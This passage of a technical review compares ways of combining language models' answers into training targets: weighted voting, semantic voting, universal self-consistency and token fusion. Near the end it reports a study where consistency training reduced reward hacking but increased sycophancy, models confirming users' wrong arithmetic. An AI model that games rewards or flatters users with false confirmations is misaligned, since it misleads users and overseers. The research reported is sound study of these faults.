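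Weights that suit one exam also don't always suit the next. Komiyama and colleagues used the AIME 2024 answer key to fit weights for 165 groups of three models. On AIME 2025, the weighted vote matched or beat the best single model in 106 of those groups.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, graded 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. No vote, however weighted, can choose the right answer to these problems, because no model gave it. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so low pairwise correlations can make shared failures seem rarer than they are.

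In Liu's smaller panel, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions.

Some of these shared errors are probably grading errors. Liu found a right solution to 98.6% of the MATH-500 problems in only 12 samples from one model, which is hard to reconcile with 67 models all failing on 5.2%. Liu's panel also scored 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% alone on Chen's sample from the same benchmark. Liu also inspected the six GPQA questions with a unanimous answer that was marked wrong. Two of those answers were right but in a form the grader didn't recognise. In a third case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram. Valid answers in an unusual form can therefore make models seem to make more mistakes, and more similar ones, than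 they do.

### Weighting models by accuracy

Majority vote gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. *Beyond Majority Voting*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proposes two alternatives. The one called Optimal Weight gives a model with accuracy x, on questions with K options, a vote worth

w = ln( (K − 1)x / (1 − x) )

The formula assumes that models err independently and that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. A model with accuracy x then picks the right one of K options (K − 1)x / (1 − x) times as often as any particular wrong one. Because the errors are independent, these ratios multiply across models, so their logarithms add.

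In the five-answer pond pool, three models answer that the water rises and two correctly answer that it falls. "Stays the same" is a third option, so K is 3. If the three wrong models are usually right 60% of the time, each of their votes is worth ln 3, or 1.10, for a total of 3.30. If the other two are usually right 80% of the time, each of their votes is worth ln 8, or 2.08, and the right answer wins with 4.16. If those two were usually right 70% of the time instead, their total would be 3.08 and the wrong answer would win.

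These accuracies can't be measured without an answer key. The paper estimates them from how often the models agree across many questions, since independent models can agree often only if they are accurate.

### Inverse Surprising Popularity

The other rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses the record of agreement directly. For each model, it estimates from past questions how that model would have voted if the other models had given the answers they did not give. It then selects the answer whose actual vote count most exceeds the expected count.

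An example from the paper has four models and two options. Models A and B are always right, while C and D guess. On one question, A and B answer "falls" and C and D answer "rises", so a majority vote is tied. If B had answered "rises", A would never have answered "falls", so B contributes 0 to A's average. Different answers from C or D would give no information about A's, so each contributes 0.5. A's average is 0.33, as is B's. C and D are expected to answer "falls" half the time, whatever the others answer.

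| Answer | Votes | Expected votes | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls (right) | 2 | 1.67 | +0.33 |
| Rises (wrong) | 2 | 2.33 | −0.33 |

Using the same records, the original Surprisingly Popular rule would choose "rises". It predicts each vote from the answers the others actually gave, so it predicts that A and B will agree, and their agreement counts for little.

With two options, the inverse rule becomes a weighted vote in which each model's weight is 1 plus its average correlation with the others. A and B get 1.33 votes each, and C and D get 1. These adjustments are small, and if we drop "stays the same" from the pond question, the rule can't overturn the 3 to 2 majority unless the three wrong models have mostly disagreed with one another on other questions.

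Models can also agree often without being accurate. If A and B were instead two copies of one model that guesses, they would still always agree with each other and agree with C and D half the time. The record of agreement would be identical, so they would still get 1.33 votes each, even though they would be right only half the time.

The mathematical guarantees don't cover this case. The inverse rule is guaranteed to give the right answer a larger average lead than majority vote does if the models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed. An extension allows some questions to be harder for every model, but it still requires every model to do at least as well as guessing on every question, so the models can't favour the same wrong answer.

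The measured gains were small but fairly consistent. These are accuracies for one strong model from each of four families, including GPT-4o:

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

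MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each. In the ARMMAN task, the models predict which women will drop out of a maternal health programme. UltraFeedback comes closest to producing a training target, because the models choose the better of two answers and each choice could become a preference pair. But the paper measures only whether the choices are correct and doesn't train a student on them.

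### Delegating uncertain votes

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, look beyond the final answers to the reasoning behind them. Their experiment uses one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so it tests a way of counting votes and not the benefit of combining models. The model answers each question 128 times, and the method sorts the answers into 16 groups of eight:

1. Each group votes for its most common answer.
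2. If the eight answers agree, the group keeps most of its vote. The more they differ, the more of its vote it passes on.
3. It passes that share to groups with similar reasoning, as measured by embeddings.
4. Those groups keep or pass on what they receive in the same way, until every vote has reached an answer.

On one philosophy question, the groups voted 10 to 6 for a wrong answer. The six groups with the right answer had reasoned similarly, while the reasoning of the other ten had little in common. Enough of the majority's vote shifted to the minority that the right answer won 8.94 to 7.06.

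Delegation raised accuracy on the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions from 40.7% with majority vote to 42.2%. On the contested questions, it corrected 366 wrong answers and changed 185 correct answers to wrong ones.

Sakai and colleagues also derive when a minority wins. Suppose a majority of k groups faces a minority of m, and n is their total. Let r be the amount of vote that a group on one side passes on for every unit it keeps, and λ the fraction of this that crosses to the other side. The minority wins if

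n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

where 1 stands for the majority and 2 for the minority. Nothing in the condition depends on which side is right. On an engineering question with a 7 to 7 tie, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, so they won.

Attempts to detect such cases without an answer key failed. The model's estimates of how likely its answers were to be true separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance. In a 100-question pilot, two automatic ways of choosing between versions of the method did no better than always using the best version.

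### When votes can reveal a right minority

A correct answer with less than half the votes can still win a plurality vote if the wrong votes are split among several answers. But if a single wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one, the votes on that question alone provide no reason to prefer the correct one.

If the models' errors are close to independent, the models that agree with the rest most often on other questions are probably the most accurate, and their votes can count for more. But this independence can't be confirmed from the votes. Models that share training data or a textbook convention also agree often, and weighting by agreement gives them more influence. When every model gives the same wrong answer, weighting can't help because there is no other answer to favor.

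Extra questions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes the test. For example, a model with a firm misconception about the pond would accept that the level rises and deny that it falls.

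### Labels from several models

Of these studies, only Liu trained student models. Fine-tuning students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models produced most of the improvement that labels from an answer key produced. The consequences below are inferences from the other studies' test-time results.

Keeping only unanimous labels should work well for maths and less well for science. Liu's four models agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right. Even allowing for some grading errors, a student trained on the GPQA labels would learn a fair number of wrong answers that looked certain because the models agreed. If the student's own votes then supplied the next labels, training could amplify these mistakes.

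Preference pairs can mark the right answer as rejected, as they can when the votes come from a single model. Discarding questions on which the models disagree avoids this, but it also removes many of the questions where a second model could have corrected the first.

A single weight per model recovers those answers poorly, because it favours the model that is best overall, even on topics where a weaker one is more accurate. A small set of checked answers from each subject would let a developer weight the models separately for each subject, and would also reveal subjects where the models share confident errors. Without such a set, it seems safer to leave out close relatives of models already in the pool, since the inverse rule would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

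## Semantic voting as a source of preferred and rejected answers

An exact-match vote finds no majority when every answer is worded differently. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that work with images, points out that sampled captions are typically all distinct, so the vote picks an arbitrary one and training reinforces it. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues replace exact matching with similarity between sentence embeddings, and use the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. They tested the method mainly on translation and summarisation. In all their experiments, a single model trains on its own answers.

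### From 64 samples to one pair

For each text to translate or summarise, the pipeline runs through these steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with SimCSE, a small embedding model.
3. Group the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for regions where points lie close together. A cluster needs at least five answers.
4. Keep the largest cluster and discard everything else.
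5. Score each remaining answer by its average cosine similarity to the others.
6. Make the highest scorer the preferred answer and the lowest scorer the rejected one.

If C is the largest cluster and e(a) is the embedding of answer a, the score is

S(a) = (1/|C|) Σ cos(e(a), e(b)), summed over every other answer b in C

This is MBR with cosine similarity as the utility function, although Jiang and colleagues derive it from majority voting and don't mention MBR. So the whole procedure is MBR inside the largest cluster, which Eikema and colleagues tested for picking answers at test time.

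The rule for choosing pairs also appeared in earlier work. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained translation models on the best and worst of 8 to 32 samples, with BLEURT as the utility. On Chinese-to-English translation, this raised BLEURT from about 60 to 63.9. Pairing each answer with the next one in the ranking instead gave only 60.4 with 32 samples, so small differences in MBR score seem to be mostly noise. This may be a problem for semantic voting, because clustering removes the most distant answers before scoring and so narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

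### The pond pool after clustering

HDBSCAN adapts to the density of the points and wouldn't work on a pool of seven answers, so we illustrate clustering with a simpler rule. We link any two answers with a similarity of at least 0.7 and treat linked answers as a cluster. With the invented scores from the pond puzzle, R1, R2 and R3 form one cluster, F1 and F2 form another, and F3 and F4 are each alone.

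Four of the seven answers are correct, but the three wrong ones form the largest cluster, so no correct answer reaches the training data. The three wrong answers also have equal scores, so the preferred and rejected answers are picked from them at random. DPO then trains the student to prefer one phrasing of the same mistake over another.

The filter prevents a worse result here, because without it F3 or F4 would be the rejected answer, as with ordinary MBR pairs. A looser filter would also be worse than this one. With a threshold of 0.6, F1 and F2 join the wrong answers in a cluster of five, where each wrong answer averages 0.75 and F1 and F2 each average 0.675. The student would then learn to prefer a wrong answer to F1 or F2.

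The example assumes that an embedding model places F1 closer to the wrong R1 than to the right F3. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tests for this kind of confusion with 875 opinions about political and social topics. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion twice, once with similar words but the opposite stance and once with the same stance in different words. Three widely used embedding models placed the rewrite with the same stance closer to the original in 6%, 8% and 27% of cases, and a fourth did so in 48%, about the same as guessing.

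These were deliberately hard cases, and SimCSE wasn't one of the four models. It was trained to keep contradictory sentences apart, so it may separate "rises" from "falls" better. Contradictions may also matter less in translation. Semantic voting worked almost as well on one Qwen model with BGE-en, a close relative of the embedding model that scored 6%.

### When the largest cluster is right

Now suppose that two other correct answers replace F3 and F4 in the pool:

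| Label | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| F5 | The water level falls, because the rock in the boat displaced its weight in water and now displaces only its volume. |
| F6 | It drops. A sunken rock pushes aside its own volume of water, but a boat carrying it has to push aside the rock's weight. |

Suppose F5 has a similarity of 0.9 to F1 and F2, and F6 has a similarity of 0.75 to F1, F2 and F5. If neither has a similarity above 0.6 to any wrong answer, the largest cluster is F1, F2, F5 and F6. F1, F2 and F5 each have an average similarity of 0.85 to the other answers in the cluster, while F6 averages 0.75, so F6 becomes the rejected answer. It is correct, but its wording is the least typical in the cluster. The filter has discarded the wrong answers, so the student doesn't learn to avoid them.

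This is an inference from the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues don't measure how many rejected answers were valid. In translation, the least typical answer in a cluster may well have a missing clause or a wrong word, in which case the student should learn to avoid it.

The semantic voting ranking correlated weakly with the scores of MetricX, a neural translation metric used here without reference translations. For two models and four languages, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.10 and 0.24, while random rankings stayed below 0.02. A tau of 0.2 means that the two rankings put about 60% of pairs in the same order. The preference pairs are probably more reliable than this, because the top and bottom answers should be easier to order than a random pair, but a fair share of them may still be the wrong way round.

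### Training results on six models

Jiang and colleagues trained three Llama and three Qwen models and compared semantic voting with two other ways of choosing pairs. In self-judging, the model grades its own answers on a five-point scale. Entropy minimisation prefers the answer that the model generated with the most confident next-token predictions and rejects the one with the least confident. These are average BLEU scores for translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish:

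| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting's main advantage is that it never failed badly. Across translation and summarisation, with two metrics for each task, it improved 64 of 66 scores, left one unchanged and lowered one by a tenth of a point. Entropy minimisation, by contrast, cut the largest Llama model's BLEU score on German from 20.2 to zero.

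Entropy minimisation beat semantic voting on 21 of the 66 scores, and 11 of those were for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On news summaries, that model's BLEURT score rose from 16.3 to 39.0 with entropy minimisation, but only to 20.4 with semantic voting.

Formatting may explain part of this. The models had to put their final answer in a marked box so that a script could find it. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 37.9 on the same summaries before training, which suggests that the larger model's low score came from answers the script couldn't read. Semantic voting leaves badly formatted answers out of its pairs. When the researchers used them as rejected answers instead, the smallest Llama model's average BLEU rose from 5.1 to 6.9, but the smallest Qwen model's fell from 18.4 to 15.7. Some of the weaker models' measured gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than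 better translation.

The models trained on the source texts later used to test them, but saw no reference translations. On older test sets outside their training data, average BLEU rose from 18.6 to 20.9 for the smallest Qwen model and from 7.3 to 8.2 for the smallest Llama model, although the Llama model got worse at French. Semantic voting also improved win rates on AlpacaEval, even though Wu and colleagues got a weak test-time result with one embedding model as the utility.

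Building the pairs took 0.1% to 5% as long as it did with the other two methods. SimCSE encodes each of the 64 answers once, and comparing the vectors takes little computation, so the time needed doesn't grow with the size of the model being trained. But all three methods require generating the samples first, so the total time falls by a smaller proportion.

### Reversing the pairs

Some models get better at reasoning even when trained on corrupted rewards, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that semantic voting finds better answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every pair and repeated the training. The reversed pairs always gave worse results than the normal ones, and in nearly all cases the model performed worse than before training. The drops also tended to be largest where normal training had helped most.

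This is good evidence that typical answers are better than atypical ones on average, but it doesn't show that any particular rejected answer is bad. If 70% of the rejected answers contained errors and the other 30% were merely unusual, reversing the pairs would still be harmful.

### Do stray samples distort the vote?

Jiang and colleagues filter the pool because they think answers far from the rest can skew the vote, especially with less capable models. In their example, the model has to translate the German phrase "Facepalm und im Boden versinken". One candidate is still mostly in German and another stops after the first word, so nothing is lost by discarding such answers.

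One stray answer has little effect on which answer wins. If it is about equally unlike all the others, it lowers their average similarity scores by about the same amount. It has a larger effect at the bottom of the ranking, where it becomes the rejected answer. Filtering out stray answers therefore mostly changes what the student learns to avoid. Stray answers can take the top place only if there are many of them and they resemble one another.

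The experiments support filtering only for a weak model. Without clustering, the smallest Llama model did consistently worse, while the smallest Qwen model did about as well or slightly better. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the Llama model produces more off-topic answers. The choice of clustering algorithm also mattered for the Llama model, whose average BLEU was 3.9 with Mean Shift instead of 5.1. For both models, pairing an answer from the largest cluster with one from the smallest, without semantic voting, gave much worse results.

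So for a capable model, the filter can discard valid answers without a measured benefit. In the original pond pool, the stray answers are F3 and F4, both correct. Removing only those two widens the wrong answers' lead over F1 from 0.017 to 0.075.

Semantic voting also handles a correct minority answer badly if four or fewer of the 64 samples give it, because the answer can't form its own cluster. The method either drops it or puts it in a larger cluster, where it will probably rank near the bottom and may become the rejected answer.

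### Less varied output

If training penalises atypical answers, a model's output should become more uniform. Jiang and colleagues checked this with the largest Qwen model. On the six tasks, the spread of its answer embeddings fell by 11% to 21%, while the variety of words it used fell by less than 2%. This fits the F6 example but doesn't confirm it, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will also produce more similar translations.

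The researchers doubt that the loss of variety is a serious practical problem, arguing that developers rarely repeat self-training over many rounds and that a higher sampling temperature can reverse the loss. But Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, and TTRL takes a new vote throughout training. A higher temperature also makes all unlikely wordings more probable, including wrong ones, so it doesn't specifically bring back the valid phrasings that training suppressed.

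### Voting on claims instead of whole answers

In *SERPO*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clustering on questions whose answers have several parts, using requests for medical advice from HealthBench and scholarly questions from ResearchQA. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models on the models' own answers. Both voting methods used 16 answers per question.

In the version closest to semantic voting, a frozen copy of the model reduced each answer to its main recommendation, and answers in the largest cluster earned the reward. This clustering used shared words instead of embeddings. Another version split the answers into separate claims and rewarded each answer for covering the claims that at least half of the pool supported. The researchers' own method, SERPO, has the model write grading criteria for each question by comparing its better and worse answers. GPT-5.1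 graded the trained models using the benchmarks' official criteria:

| Reward | HealthBench, 4B | HealthBench, 9B | ResearchQA, 4B | ResearchQA, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 32.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 68.6 |
| Largest cluster | 34.3 | 53.8 | 57.9 | 67.4 |
| Common claims | 43.7 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 83.2 |

Voting on claims is less likely to penalise unusual valid phrasing, because an answer in unfamiliar words can earn the full reward if the judge recognises its claims. A correct claim that appears in fewer than half of the answers neither raises nor lowers the reward. With SERPO, a safety warning that appears in only a quarter of the answers can still earn a reward if the model writes a criterion for it.

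## Universal self-consistency, or asking a model which answer the others support

Chen and colleagues introduced universal self-consistency (USC) in 2023. It replaces exact matching and embeddings with a language model that reads the whole pool in one prompt and picks the answer most consistent with the others. In every experiment below, a single model wrote all the answers in each pool, and only one study trained a model on USC's choices.

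### One prompt instead of a vote

The prompt contains the question, a numbered list of responses and an instruction to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". The model, usually the same one that wrote the responses, replies with the number of its choice. USC therefore needs neither a trained grader nor a script to extract final answers.

Chen and colleagues sampled eight responses per question. On maths problems, they compared USC with an exact-match vote. On programming tasks, the vote ran every program and chose one with the most common output, whereas USC only read the code. The last column shows how often at least one of the eight responses was right:

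| Task | Model | Greedy | Vote | USC | Any right response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (maths) | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | GPT-3.5 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE (Python) | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA (open questions) | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |

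USC scored within half a point of the vote on all four tasks where a vote was possible. It also missed about as many right answers as the vote did. On about a fifth of the MATH problems, USC picked a wrong response even though the pool contained a right one.

Universal self-consistency improved long summaries a little. For government reports of about 7,900 words, it raised ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a human summary) from 38.8 with greedy decoding to 40.2. For transcripts of TV episodes, it raised ROUGE-1 from 30.6 to 31.7, although BERTScore fell slightly.

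### What "consistent" leaves to the model

A vote has a stated rule for what counts as agreement, and USC doesn't. With the pond pool, a model could follow the instruction in at least three ways:

| How the model chooses | All seven answers | R1, R2, R3, F1 and F3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts answers by meaning | Falls (right) | Rises (wrong) |
| Follows similar wording | Rises (wrong) | Rises (wrong) |
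| Works out the physics | Falls (right) | Falls (right) |

USC is attractive because it counts answers by meaning, so F3 and F4 would get full votes despite their unusual phrasing. But if a model picks "falls" from the seven answers, we can't tell whether it counted the answers or solved the puzzle, because the two methods give different results only when the right answer is in the minority.

Chen and colleagues found some signs that the model counts how often answers appear. On maths problems, USC and the vote chose the same answer more often than either was right. In one example, every response gave a different list of countries where people drink less coffee than in Mexico, and the model picked the response whose countries came up most often across all the lists. But USC sometimes picked a right answer when the vote was wrong, which could be luck or the model judging which answer was correct.

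Small changes to the instruction also affect the results. Asking the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1 on the government reports from 40.2 to 42.4. So consistency wasn't the best criterion for that task, at least as measured by word overlap.

### How often USC finds the majority

A more direct test checks whether the chosen answer belongs to the largest group of answers that agree. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, did this with ten responses per question. They counted exact matches for short answers and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the chosen long answer gave the most common conclusion.

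Latent self-consistency (LSC) compares vectors instead of having a model read all the answers together. It appends six special tokens to each finished answer and averages the model's internal states at those tokens. It then picks the answer whose vector is most similar to the others, giving more weight to close neighbours. Training changes only the embeddings of the six tokens, about 25,000 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. It aims to give answers with the same conclusion similar vectors, whatever their wording.

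In the pond pool, this should put F1 closer to F3 than to R1. On MATH, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LSC reached 52.6% accuracy, and 43.9% when Oh and Lee replaced LSC's vectors with those of a standard sentence-embedding model.

They also tested the weighted unigram consistency score (WUCS), which picks the answer that shares the most words with the others, weighting the overlap by the model's probabilities. It needs almost no computation, but it depends heavily on phrasing. F1 shares seven different words, including "water", "level" and "because", with the wrong answer R1, but only "the" with the correct answer F3.

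These are average accuracies on six short-answer and five long-answer benchmarks, along with how often each method picked the majority answer:

| Model | Method | Short answers | Long answers | Picked the majority answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | Exact vote | 72.2 | – | – |
| Llama 8B | WUCS | 70.0 | 63.8 | 80.3% |
| Llama 8B | USC | 67.7 | 64.8 | 79.1% |
| Llama 8B | LSC | 72.3 | 65.2 | 93.0% |
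| Llama 70B | Exact vote | 82.7 | – | – |
| Llama 70B | WUCS | 81.1 | 76.7 | 86.6% |
| Llama 70B | USC | 82.5 | 76.8 | 90.1% |
| Llama 70B | LSC | 82.6 | 77.6 | 97.3% |

A random pick from the smaller model's pools belonged to the majority 74.9% of the time, so USC was only about four points better than chance at the task in its instructions. The larger model did better but still missed the majority in a tenth of cases.

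Picking the majority answer less often didn't always make results worse. On TruthfulQA with the larger model, USC picked the majority answer less often than LSC (86.5% against 94.1%) but a truthful answer more often (50.6% against 48.8%). The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, but an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did not. Oh and Lee attribute such gains to the model reasoning about the answers rather than counting them, but they didn't count the individual cases, and the differences are small. They also prompted the model for the most consistent "and plausible" answer, which encourages it to judge correctness in a way the original wording doesn't.

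Ontalvilla and colleagues used wording close to the original. With four answers per problem on MATH-500, USC scored 88.3 with Qwen 3 8B, and an exact vote scored 86.4. Clustering the embeddings of the final answers scored 87.7 without any judgement of correctness, so much of the gap between USC and the exact vote could come from ties, or from exact matching treating "2/3" and its typeset form as different answers, rather than from judging correctness.

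### Order and length

Language models that compare several texts often favour certain positions in the list. Chen and colleagues shuffled the responses five times and found little effect on average scores. Accuracy on GSM8K, for example, was 89.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Individual picks could still change with the order, since gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

This suggests that a developer with several teachers should shuffle the answers separately for each prompt. If one teacher's answers always come first, even a slight preference for the first position would consistently favour that teacher.

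Length is a bigger problem, because USC has to fit all the answers in one prompt, while an exact vote can include any number. In tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B could fit only eight solutions to a MATH-500 problem. USC scored 88.3 with those eight, while an exact vote over 128 solutions scored 91.2.

USC can do worse than an exact vote even when all the answers fit in the prompt. With 16 solutions per problem, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 with USC and 67.3 with an exact vote. Oh and Lee found a similar gap on MATH, where going from 5 to 20 responses raised the exact vote's accuracy from 32.8% to 38.3%, but USC's only from 28.6% to 29.5%. Chen and colleagues had already seen USC get worse on GSM8K with 16 responses, and suggested that models struggle with long prompts and count imperfectly. They recommended using about eight responses. Newer models may handle more, but these experiments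 don't include them.

USC did worst on news summaries. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that it scored below a random pick at every pool size they tried, from 4 to 256 summaries. With the Llama model, ROUGE-1 was 29.2 for a random summary and 28.2 for USC's choice among 16. Choosing a summary near the centre of the largest embedding cluster raised the score to 29.7, so picking a typical summary can work, but the small models seem to have chosen badly. In Oh and Lee's experiments, USC also lowered ROUGE-1 on news summaries for both 8-billion-parameter models, but left it unchanged for the 70-billion-parameter one.

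### Fine-grained self-consistency

USC can only return an answer that is already in the pool. In *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) have the model write a new answer instead. Their method, fine-grained self-consistency (FSC), puts five answers in a prompt and asks the model to extract what most of them have in common and combine it into a final answer.

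Combining answers can work even when every answer is wrong. Suppose three programs each have three steps and one bug, and the bug is in a different step in each program. Each step is then right in two of the three programs, so combining the most common version of each step gives a correct program.

On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, Wang and colleagues sorted the results by how many of the five programs were right. These are the percentages of problems solved:

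| Right programs in the pool | Random pick | USC, GPT-3.5 | FSC, GPT-3.5 | USC, GPT-4 | FSC, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 27.9 | 16.6 | 29.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
| 4 of 5 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 97.2 |

When only one program was right, USC did worse than a random pick. FSC did better than random, but still failed on about 70% of those problems. Some of its successes may come from the model using its own knowledge of Python to fix bugs as it writes a new program, rather than from combining common parts.

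Over the whole benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 74.5 with FSC and 70.5 with USC. On maths, an exact vote beat FSC with GPT-3.5 (41.9 to 39.5 on MATH), but FSC was slightly ahead with GPT-4 (56.0 to 55.5).

A step that keeps what the answers share is likely to also remove true details that only one answer contains. Suppose five models explain how to clean mould off a bathroom wall. All five recommend diluted bleach, four say to open a window, three say to wear gloves, and one warns against mixing bleach with ammonia. If FSC keeps only the points that most answers make, the new answer recommends bleach, ventilation and gloves. It reads well and every sentence in it is true, but a student trained on it would see bleach recommended without the most important warning.

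Wang and colleagues don't test for this kind of loss. They measure how much the final answer overlaps with the pool in four-word sequences, and FSC beats USC on this measure, but overlap can't show whether a detail is missing. In their one worked summary, about the wedding of the tennis player Andy Murray, the model kept the phrase "two-time Grand Slam champion", which only one of the five summaries contained, and dropped the fact that the wedding was on Saturday, which three of them mentioned. A detail found in only one answer can therefore survive, but the method has no rule for choosing which of these details to keep.

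Two optional steps change which answers the model is shown. The first is a filter that takes ten generated answers and discards the half with the lowest average word overlap with the rest. This raised GPT-3.5's HumanEval score from 74.5 to 75.5, but in the pond pool it would probably remove F3 and F4 first. The second clusters similar answers and keeps one from each cluster, which cut the input by about a quarter with little change in accuracy. This should help unusual answers, because three near-copies such as R1, R2 and R3 would count as one, but it also removes information about how many answers supported each view from the model's input.

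### Training on the model's choice

Few studies train on answers that USC selected, so its value as a source of training targets is mostly inferred from test-time results. One exception is *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, which uses USC as a baseline for training Qwen3.5-9B. The model answers each prompt four times, and a frozen copy picks the most consistent response. A response gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the chosen one and 0 otherwise. When answers come from a fixed list of labels, a plain vote replaces the frozen copy's choice.

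Four free-text responses are rarely identical, so this reward is normally 1 for one response and 0 for the other three. With GRPO, the winner then has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training therefore makes the other three less likely, even if they agree completely with the winner and were the reason the model chose it.

The clearest test is PrefEval, which measures whether a model's recommendations respect a preference that the user expressed earlier in the conversation. These are averages over three training runs:

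| Training reward | PrefEval accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 44.7 |
| USC | 41.4 |
| Model judges each response separately | 46.7 |
| Comparative evidence | 75.4 |

USC's score varied by about six points between runs, so the overall drop could be due to chance. USC gained 7.0 points on one of the benchmark's three parts and lost 5.3 and 11.8 points on the other two.

Another serious problem was that the selector's input included the question and the four responses but not the user's preference. The untrained model failed on more than half of the test prompts, so the response most like the others would often have been a generic recommendation that ignored the preference, and the selector could not detect this. A better implementation would include the whole conversation, but that alone might not help much, since the model that judged each response separately was given the preference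 and gained only two points.

The study's own method did far better with the same frozen model. It merges responses with the same meaning, so how often an answer appears doesn't count. For each pair of distinct answers, the model writes factual statements that would favour one over the other, then checks them against the conversation.

A student trained on USC's selections would inherit the selector's consistent preferences. Random errors, such as a different pick after a shuffle, would partly average out over many prompts. If the selector tends to pick common wording, the student would learn to write that way. If it tends to pass over a lone correct answer, the student would see the popular mistake more often. A selector that judges correctness could select some correct minority answers, but when the same model wrote the pool, it is likely to share the misconceptions behind the wrong ones.

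USC also makes doubtful targets hard to filter out. A vote produces a count, which ScPO and SCRL use to discard weak majorities. USC returns only the index of the chosen response, so a choice from a nearly unanimous pool looks the same as a guess among eight unrelated answers. LSC produces a usable score, although its confidence was off by an average of 14 percentage points on MATH, compared with 8 for an exact vote. USC also doesn't rank the remaining answers, so building a preference pair for DPO requires another way to choose the rejected one.

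In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models a known fault and then trained them with seven methods that encourage consistency, most of which use answers the model itself wrote or selected. They didn't test USC. The training usually reduced reward hacking but usually increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. They suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear erratically and can strengthen those that appear reliably. If the same is true of USC, it would filter out a teacher's occasional mistakes but pass on its habitual ones.

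## Fusing the models' next-token probabilities

Token-level fusion combines the teachers' next-token probabilities into one distribution for the student to match, whereas voting and universal self-consistency start from finished answers. Fusion doesn't require a vote between answers, but it does need a text for the teachers to score, and the results depend heavily on who wrote that text.

### A distribution as the target

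Suppose a training text begins "The water level falls". In supervised fine-tuning, the target after "level" is the single word "falls", and every other word counts as wrong. A soft target might instead give "falls" 0.6, "drops" 0.3 and "rises" 0.1, so the student also learns that "drops" is a good alternative. If P is the target distribution and q is the student's, the loss at one position is

−Σᵥ P(v) log q(v)

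where v runs over the vocabulary. It is lowest when q equals P.

Fusion methods often add this to the ordinary language-modelling loss. With yₜ as the word that the text contains at position t, the sum is

L = −λ Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ) − (1 − λ) Σₜ Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

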